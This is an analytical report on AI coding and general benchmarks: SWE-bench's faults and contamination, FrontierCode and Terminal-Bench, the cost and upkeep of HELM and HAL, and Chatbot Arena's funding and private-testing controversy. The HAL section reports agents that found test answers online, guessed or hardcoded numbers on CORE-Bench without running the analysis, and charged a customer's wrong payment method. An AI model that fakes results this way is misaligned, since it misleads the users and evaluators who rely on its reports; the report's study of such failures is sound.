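Some tasks also stop working over time because they need a network connection or rely on versions of other programs that no longer work together, and testers have left such tasks out. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484. The effect seems small, since leaving out Epoch AI's other 16 tasks would change one model's score by 0.1 percentage points. The SWE-bench team has since fixed many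 of these faults.

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, remarked that the team seldom updated the official leaderboard, but he welcomed a new run on current models because the developers had not reported the scores themselves. The team ran every model with the same simple agent, so differences in score came from the models, not the software around them. On 23 February 2026, four days after Willison's post, OpenAI announced that it had stopped using the test.

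### Why OpenAI gave it up

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault.

It picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

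| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the problem doesn't call for | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, though the 362 tasks outside the difficult group may contain faults too. Epoch AI had earlier been confident in an estimate of 5% to 10%, partly because three reviewers had checked every task, but 16.4% is well above that range. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

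In one faulty task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests call a function named get_annotation. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had written an automatic filter in 2023 to remove such tasks. Neither the filter nor OpenAI's three reviewers in 2024 caught this one, which suggests that even expensive checking misses many faulty tasks.

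The evidence of contamination is persuasive, but it doesn't show how widespread the problem is. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have leaked them, OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not report the share of tasks for which each model had memorized the answer.

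GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the Django release that introduced a parameter the tests required but the task description did not mention. If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, about as much as the best score had improved in the previous six months.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own model. But its audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it was likely to miss tests that were too lenient. Such tests seem to matter, as *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an independent evaluator, in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote code that human maintainers would not accept.

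### Successors from companies

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data supplier Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, and some of the problems would take a professional days to solve. Scale AI publishes part of the benchmark but keeps a held-out set and a commercial set secret, publishing only results for the commercial set. Widely used models scored below 45% when the benchmark came out.

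OpenAI reports scores on the public part, so the secret problems don't protect those scores from contamination. When OpenAI asked models about the public problems, it found some contamination, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models. Cognition took the opposite approach to SWE-bench and paid heavily for human work. According to Lu and colleagues, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. That is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Cognition keeps the tasks secret.

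The maintainers also judge more than whether the code works. In one task, the model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could send the two parts to different places. SWE-bench's method would probably have passed it. The drawback is that scores now depend on the maintainers' taste and, for some criteria, on a language model's judgement.

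Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. Elsewhere in their post, they apply the 81% figure to both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions, and to "other leading benchmarks" in general. Outsiders can't determine which claim is right without access to the tasks. Epoch AI had enough information to call SWE-bench Verified flawed, but it labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

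Cognition ranks its own model on its own test. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Nearly seven weeks later, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version, and SWE-2 came out of it badly:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
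| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, lost about as many points, which suggests that Cognition had not tuned SWE-2 to the older version. A company that wanted to flatter its own model would probably not have published this table. But Cognition also has a commercial tie to Anthropic, whose Claude model leads the ranking. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) advertises that Cognition uses Claude models in its product Devin. Because Cognition has to choose models for Devin, it also has a reason to want accurate results.

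### Terminal-Bench

The main successor with university roots is Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer's text interface. Stanford and the Laude Institute, a non-profit that supports computer science research, led work on version 2.0, which had nearly 100 contributors, according to Snorkel AI (2025). Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that Anthropic featured the benchmark early, in the release of Claude 4, although the model's 43.2% was the lowest score in the release.

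Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, and *Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that the best agents scored below 65%. By September 2026, six of the seven models that Cognition compared on version 2.1 scored between 88% and 93%. On version 4, the same seven models scored from 7.6% to 57.9%.

The team now plans for upkeep as part of the design and calls Terminal-Bench a "continuous benchmark". It numbers versions like software, and a change in the first digit means users should run every model again. For version 4.0, it removed the tasks that all the latest models solved in five out of five attempts and fixed 19 others. This keeps the test difficult but small. With the 66 remaining tasks, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

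Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, and agents sometimes find the solutions online, so its team has an AI judge examine every successful attempt that a company submits and lets the company contest the verdict. Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret makes most of this work unnecessary.

Snorkel AI, a data supplier, provides some of the labour and support for Terminal-Bench. Its staff wrote tasks and assessed the difficulty of the whole set for version 2.0, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the benchmark under the company's Open Benchmarks Grants. One Snorkel AI contributor describes stress-testing the tasks and reporting faults to the team, which fixed many before version 3.0 and some in 4.0, but has yet to fix others. Terminal-Bench-Science, a Stanford-led offshoot, advertises that scientists, "not model developers or data vendors", set its standard, a claim that would be harder to make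 about Terminal-Bench itself.

### Who can repair a test

| Benchmark | Source of money or labour | Tasks | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | NSF grant, Oracle award | Public | Original team, with few leaderboard updates |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Public | Original team fixes faults; OpenAI has stopped using it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale AI | Partly secret | Scale AI |
| FrontierCode | Cognition | Secret | Cognition, with three versions in under five months |
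| Terminal-Bench | Stanford, Laude Institute, volunteers, Snorkel AI | Public | The team and outside contributors, in numbered versions |

Only the owner of a secret test can maintain it. OpenAI could repair SWE-bench, and Epoch AI could run it independently, because the Princeton group had made everything public. If Cognition lost interest in FrontierCode, nobody else could correct the tasks or test new models on them unless the company shared them.

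## HELM and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what it costs a university to test every model

Besides the one-time cost of writing a benchmark, a university that wants to keep its results current has to pay to run it on each new model that developers release. SWE-bench was cheap to write, but its team could afford to run GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks. Academics can avoid most of the running cost by testing a few models for their paper and letting developers test later ones and report their own scores.

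Two university projects took on the cost of running models on many benchmarks. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) began in 2022 and mostly gives language models single questions. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from 2025, tests agents, which act over many steps. The first round of each used roughly $40,000 worth of paid access to models. HELM has since stopped adding results, and HAL had paused adding new models by April 2026.

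### HELM

Before HELM, each developer chose its own tests, so outsiders could rarely compare two models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) picked 16 core tasks for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and found that published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of them. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's early models had no dataset in common. Even on a shared dataset, changing the prompt's wording could move a model's accuracy from 30% to 80%.

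The Stanford group therefore gave 30 models from 12 organisations the same questions in the same format, usually with five worked examples before each one. This raised coverage of the core tasks to 96%. Another 26 tasks covered narrower topics such as reasoning, disinformation and copyright.

On the core tasks, HELM measured seven things where it could: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The other measures sometimes gave very different results from accuracy. A Microsoft and NVIDIA model had the third-best accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typos.

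All this took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in charges for commercial models and about 19,500 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) for the open ones. However, the paper's listed costs for each commercial model add up to $43,230. The difference is exactly three times $1,743, the amount listed for each of four models from the company Cohere, so the published total probably counts that amount only once. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the total cost, including GPU time, at roughly $100,000.

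Labour probably cost more than that. The paper has 50 authors, and if each had worked on it for one month at a salary of $60,000 a year, their time would have cost $250,000. They also relied heavily on existing datasets, so other researchers had already paid for many of the questions.

Even so, the group had to economise, using at most 1,000 questions per task and repeating each test only three times, with different worked examples each time. Liang and colleagues warn that, as a result, some of the differences they report may not be statistically significant.

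### From living benchmark to maintenance mode

Liang and colleagues wanted HELM to be a "living benchmark" that kept up with new models. It did so for several years, and expanded to cover images, audio and medicine. As late as December 2025, Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, announced another leaderboard in *HELM Arabic* (2025).

*MedHELM* (2025), the medical version of HELM, estimates that running nine models on 35 benchmarks would cost up to $11,739, which gives an idea of what each HELM update cost. Much of this is for grading, because a panel of language models marks the open-ended answers. For Meta's Llama 3.3, answering the questions cost an estimated $172 and grading cost $767.

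HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will maintain the software when they have time, but nobody will add new evaluations to the leaderboards. Volunteers still accept bug fixes and code for connecting notable new models, so anyone can run HELM on a 2027 model at their own expense, but the public leaderboards will become more outdated with each new model release. Parts of the software may stop working as companies change or withdraw the services it depends on.

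Volunteers can do this much only because HELM is open. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that Stanford published nearly all of its prompts, model outputs and scoring code, which raised the risk of contamination. Keeping the questions off the web would have only partly reduced that risk, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the company that runs it, which can store them.

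### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools, such as a web browser. The scaffold affects both the score and the cost, so a fair comparison has to vary the two parts separately. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, using two scaffolds on several of the benchmarks. The agents made 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total.

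That works out to $1.84 per attempt. HELM's commercial models had cost about half a cent per query, so each agent attempt cost nearly 400 times as much. The agents were also slow, and one benchmark could take weeks on a single machine. The team wrote software that spread the work over hundreds of rented machines and finished it in hours.

HAL publishes the cost of each result next to its accuracy, which most leaderboards do not. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with a different scaffold scored 40.0% for $1,577. Spending more on longer reasoning left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

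Kapoor and colleagues also had to limit their testing to save money. They ran most tests only once, so they could not estimate how much scores varied between runs, and they used only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

### What the records revealed

An agent's score does not show how the agent got its answers, so the team kept a record of every step. It then had a language model search 2,184 of these records for signs of cheating, broken tools and other problems.

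The most serious fault was in the official code for TAU-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers. One scaffold gave the model a file of worked examples that contained questions from the test itself. The team had already spent $1,000 on these runs and had to throw the results away.

In AssistantBench, which involves searching the web, agents came across the test's answers online in eight cases. In CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers, some guessed plausible numbers or wrote them into the code without running the analysis.

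Other faults made agents look worse than they were. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in about 40% of failed tasks. On AssistantBench, the task instructions were to leave the answer blank if unsure, but the scaffold's instructions were to write something and mark it as unsuccessful. Some attempts to abstain were therefore scored as wrong answers.

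The records also show that failures can vary greatly in seriousness. In the airline test, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. It scored zero, the same as an agent that failed without doing any harm.

These findings depend on a language model's reading of the records. People checked samples of what it flagged and agreed in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but they did not check how many problems it had missed. Anyone can confirm the TAU-bench leak without relying on the model by comparing the file with the test.

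### A worked example

The cost of keeping a leaderboard is roughly:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × price per attempt × models

GAIA, one of HAL's nine benchmarks, asks questions that require web searches and other tools. HAL used 165 of its questions. The cheapest run, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $7.80, or about 5 cents per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $122 with one scaffold, or 74 cents per question, and the most expensive run in the paper, with Claude Opus 4, cost $1,686, or just over $10. If all nine models on a leaderboard cost the same, the bill for GAIA alone would be:

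| Price per attempt | Nine models, one attempt per question | Nine models, eight attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $70 | $560 |
| $0.74 | $1,100 | $8,800 |
| $10.22 | $15,200 | $121,400 |

Paying for eight attempts at each task is worthwhile because they can show how consistent an agent is, which matters to anyone thinking of using it and can't be seen in a single run. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench result in which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸), so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. However, repeating the same tasks does not make up for having too few of them.

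Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts per task would raise the cost of HAL's first round from $40,000 to about $320,000. A five-year CAREER award, like the one that probably supported SWE-bench, provides about $120,000 a year, most of which usually goes on people. A round of HAL with single attempts would use a third of a year's money, and a round with eight attempts would use more than half of the entire award. The results would start to become outdated with the next model release.

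Longer tasks cost even more per attempt. PaperBench, written by OpenAI, has agents replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face estimates that one full evaluation costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading. Testing six models three times each would cost about $171,000. Because many groups could not afford the full version, OpenAI also released a cheaper one that does not run the code.

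### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In 2022 HELM's most accurate model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, cost $20 per million tokens, or $9,337 for about 600,000 queries. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 346,009 requests to Jev, a newer model, for $9.15, which is almost 600 times cheaper per request. Jev answers short questions, such as how to classify a text, so it can't replace the best general models. But several ordinary models are cheap too. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) made 16,564 calls to eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, for $5.35.

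A university can therefore repeat much of what HELM did in 2022 for very little money, and it can reduce the cost further by asking fewer questions. Hugging Face describes research that cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the ranking, and a method that estimates MMLU scores from 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

Reasoning models cancel out part of the saving because they write so much before they answer. HELM limited some answers to five tokens or fewer, while *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that current models typically wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per question. One model it tested, Qwen3.5-27B, costs $1.56 per million output tokens, so an answer of that length costs between 0.8 and 4.7 cents. The average query to text-davinci-002 cost 1.6 cents, so a hard question can cost three times as much with Qwen even though each token is over 90%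 cheaper.

The cost of testing agents shows less sign of falling. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents on 84 research tasks about the inner workings of neural networks. Its estimated cost per task was $1.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $0.92 for GPT-5.4 and $0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with HAL's average of $1.84 a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different. Eight attempts at every task with all three models would cost about $2,070, which many research groups could afford for one benchmark, but not for dozens.

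It is also harder to drop tasks from an agent benchmark. According to Hugging Face, the best method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing the ranking, which is much less than running each task eight times adds. Reusing existing runs is a more promising way to save money. HAL has released all of its records, so other researchers can study how the agents behaved without running them again.

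### Who covered the bill

Stanford probably paid little or none of HELM's $38,001. That figure is a list price, and the companies whose models HELM tested gave the researchers enough free credits to cover it. Anthropic and Microsoft covered the cost of testing their own unreleased models. Google, through a partnership with Stanford, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, helped fund the project. The computing company Together provided a network, including machines at Stanford, ETH Zurich and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, for testing the open models.

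HAL relied more on foundations and its own university. Its funders were Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton research programmes, while OpenAI gave credits for testing its models. Developers also give donor-funded evaluators such as METR free access to their models.

Free credits are funding from the companies being tested, so they create a conflict of interest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists payment by the developers under evaluation as a possible conflict for evaluators. HELM's results show little sign that the credits raised donors' scores. At the prices given in the HELM paper, AI21 Labs donated about $15,000 in credits, more than any company except OpenAI, but its largest model ranked near the bottom of the ten most accurate. HELM also publishes the models' outputs, which makes it hard to favour a donor unnoticed.

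Credits are more likely to affect which models get tested. HAL could run OpenAI's models on OpenAI's credits, but it skipped a run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for lack of money. That model was also far more expensive than GPT-5, so HAL might have skipped it anyway, but credits from Anthropic would have covered the cost. Google helped fund HELM, but HELM could not test Google's PaLM because Google had not given outsiders access. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their centre's relationships with developers made the work possible. A less prominent university might not get the same help.

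The acknowledgements in the two papers mention no limits on what the researchers could publish. HAL describes commercial limits that also apply to other customers. Anthropic capped spending at $5,000 a month by default, even for customers in its highest tier, so a larger evaluation needed the company's special approval. Every provider also limited how fast HAL could send requests, and an agent that hit the limit could fail without reporting why and score zero on the task. In 2025 a group of evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, proposed minimum conditions for independent testing. Dave and colleagues report that these cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

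Open models avoid most of these problems because a university can run them on its own computers or on shared public ones without asking the developer. But a leaderboard without the leading closed models would have limited use for people choosing between them.

Credits also don't pay for staff. Before HAL's software existed, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week, and the work continued after that. OpenAI broke many agents by removing a setting they relied on. Together replaced one version of DeepSeek R1 with another under the same name, so results from before and after the change were not comparable. A fault in the software that HAL used to record costs took months to fix. An engineer to handle all this, at $120,000 a year, would cost three times as much as HAL's first round and use up an entire CAREER award. HELM's policy gives no reason for the move to maintenance mode,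 but it cites the maintainers' lack of time as the reason they can no longer support research collaborations.

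## Chatbot Arena: from Berkeley research project to company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as a free website where anyone could compare AI models. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025 and renamed it first LMArena and then Arena. The company sells evaluations to developers, including some whose models it ranks. In June 2026, four weeks after HELM stopped adding results, Arena announced that it was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year.

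### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, points out that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

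*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presented the site as an answer to the weaknesses of fixed tests. Visitors keep asking new questions, which reduces the problem of contamination, and there is no answer key to correct. Visitors also write the questions and judge the answers unpaid, in return for free use of the models. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes, an average of 8,000 per model.

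The votes measure which answer people prefer, and someone who doesn't know the subject may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but as models improve, their mistakes may become harder for the public to spot.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating. On the scale Arena uses, which comes from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

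P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A has a rating of 1300 and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.25, and A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of their contests.

Arena calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A won 640 of 1,000 votes against model B, those votes alone would put A 100 points ahead. If B beat a third model, C, equally often, C would be 100 points below B, and A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters had never compared the two. This assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. The prediction could be badly wrong if, for example, A was good at conversation and C at programming.

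### From student project to $3.1 billion

Arena has raised $450 million in three rounds:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No product on sale yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

The first valuation is an estimate based on a Reuters report that the company's value had tripled by January. The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Arena's had already passed $100 million in June, as its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months*.

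The first funding round alone raised 2,500 times what HAL's first round of tests cost. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, the University of California's investment arm, led that round (Chowdhry, 2025, *LMArena*). UC Investments also co-led the January round, according to LMArena. The university therefore has a stake in a company that grew out of its own research and stands to gain when developers buy more evaluations.

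The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) describes it as detailed performance analysis for developers and other businesses, based on the judgements of Arena's users. The Information's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. It adds that some of the January money would pay for computing power to run the models Arena tests for them. HELM and HAL met this kind of cost with donated credits and grants.

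Few university benchmarks could follow the same path. Developers can download SWE-bench's tasks and run them themselves, so its makers have little to sell. Arena has a constant supply of new questions and human judgements, which developers can't easily get elsewhere. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes.

Arena's revenue rises as customers use more evaluation campaigns, contests, votes and prompts, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies. A developer that tests 20 versions of a model therefore probably brings in more revenue than one that tests a single version. Testing many versions was already controversial before Arena had a paid product.

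### Private tests and chosen scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model under code names and published only the best score. To identify the hidden models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and used the models' answers about their own identity.

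Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting those in Arena's separate ranking for images. Google tested ten, the start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. Singh and colleagues also point out that Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November, and regained it with another version the next day. This suggests that Google had several versions ready, but it doesn't show that Google hid any scores.

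Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete with those at the top of the ranking. The paper discloses that the investigation began after the Cohere researchers noticed that Arena was showing one of their models less often than rival models. The other authors include Sayash Kapoor, who worked on HAL. NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025. The abstract of the accepted version refers to Meta only as "one provider". Cohere's interest is a good reason to check the paper's figures, but Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release tests.

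### Why the best of many scores is too high

If ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times, they will get 50 heads on average, but the luckiest will probably get about 58. Anyone who saw only that result might think the coin was biased. The same thing happens when a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score.

For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of its rating (the typical size of the error due to chance) is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. The best of ten equally good versions will, on average, score 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 10 points. The expected inflation for other numbers of versions is:

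| Versions tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In its reply to the paper, Arena estimated a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That would raise a model's expected share of wins against an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.6%, but it can still change the ranking. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

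Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose between noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Singh and colleagues estimate much larger gains for versions that really differ. In their simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though one of the paper's summaries still gives about 100 points for ten versions. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. It argues that a benchmark should help a developer find a version that is truly better.

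Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The highest score will be about 42 points above the average version's true rating. About 38 of those points will reflect voters' real preference for that version, and only about 4 will be due to luck.

Arena is therefore right that luck probably explains only a small part of a large gain. But this does not answer Singh and colleagues' other complaint, which is about fairness. A developer that can try 27 versions will often beat one with equally good researchers that submits a single version, and not every developer knew it could test several.

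*Feedback on Figure 7* also argues that the error due to luck disappears as new votes come in. If Arena counted all votes equally, another 3,000 votes would halve the inflation of a model whose score was 13 points too high after its first 3,000. However, developers advertise their rank when they release a model, and journalists report it then. A correction a few weeks later will get less attention.

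### Meta's Llama 4 entry

The argument that private testing helps developers find better models also assumes that they release the version that did well. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, and users were puzzled because it seemed worse than some lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a different version from the one it released and had described the entry as "optimized for conversationality".

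In a response quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected of developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the released version to the site and promised to change its rules.

Arena could fix the mismatch between the two versions with a rule, but tuning a model to please voters is harder to deal with. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if voters prefer answers because they are more useful, but Arena can't tell from votes alone whether they do. If voters prefer friendlier or more confident answers regardless of accuracy, developers can climb the ranking without making their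 models more useful.

### Who gets the data

Developers also learn from the questions visitors ask, and Singh and colleagues found that a few developers received most of them. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, and that these two, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%. Leading academic and non-profit laboratories, including Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, together received less than 1%.

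This is partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, while no model from Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it adjusts its calculations to keep this from biasing the ratings. But the adjustment does not give smaller developers more data, and their models' ratings are less precise because they rest on fewer votes.

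Arena also objected that the paper undercounted open models, whose share Arena put at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues report nearly the same total, 38.6%, made up of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those whose developers publish only the trained model. Arena had compared its total with the 8.9% alone.

To find out how much the data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They compared the results with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

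| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Meta's model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve its MMLU score. This suggests that the model got better at the kind of question Arena's users ask without gaining general knowledge.

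Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on questions very similar to the test. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like questions, but weaker evidence of how much it would raise a model's Arena rating.

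The questions also repeat. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Some topics are also far more common than others. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. New questions protect Arena less from contamination if developers can predict many of them from the previous month's.

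Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing on Arena, though Arena had officially retired only 47. This affected a somewhat higher share of open models (87.8% to 89%) than of closed ones (80%).

A retired model's rating is based on the questions people asked while it was active, but what people ask changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model that was especially good at Russian would now be underrated. Since every rating depends on the others, this can also distort the order of the remaining models. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and found that removing one halfway through changed the ranking of the other three.

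### What Arena changed

Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That count includes image models, and some of the nine were part of the Cohere researchers' own experiment. Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, which Arena has only partly followed:

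| Recommendation | Arena's policy by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
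| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

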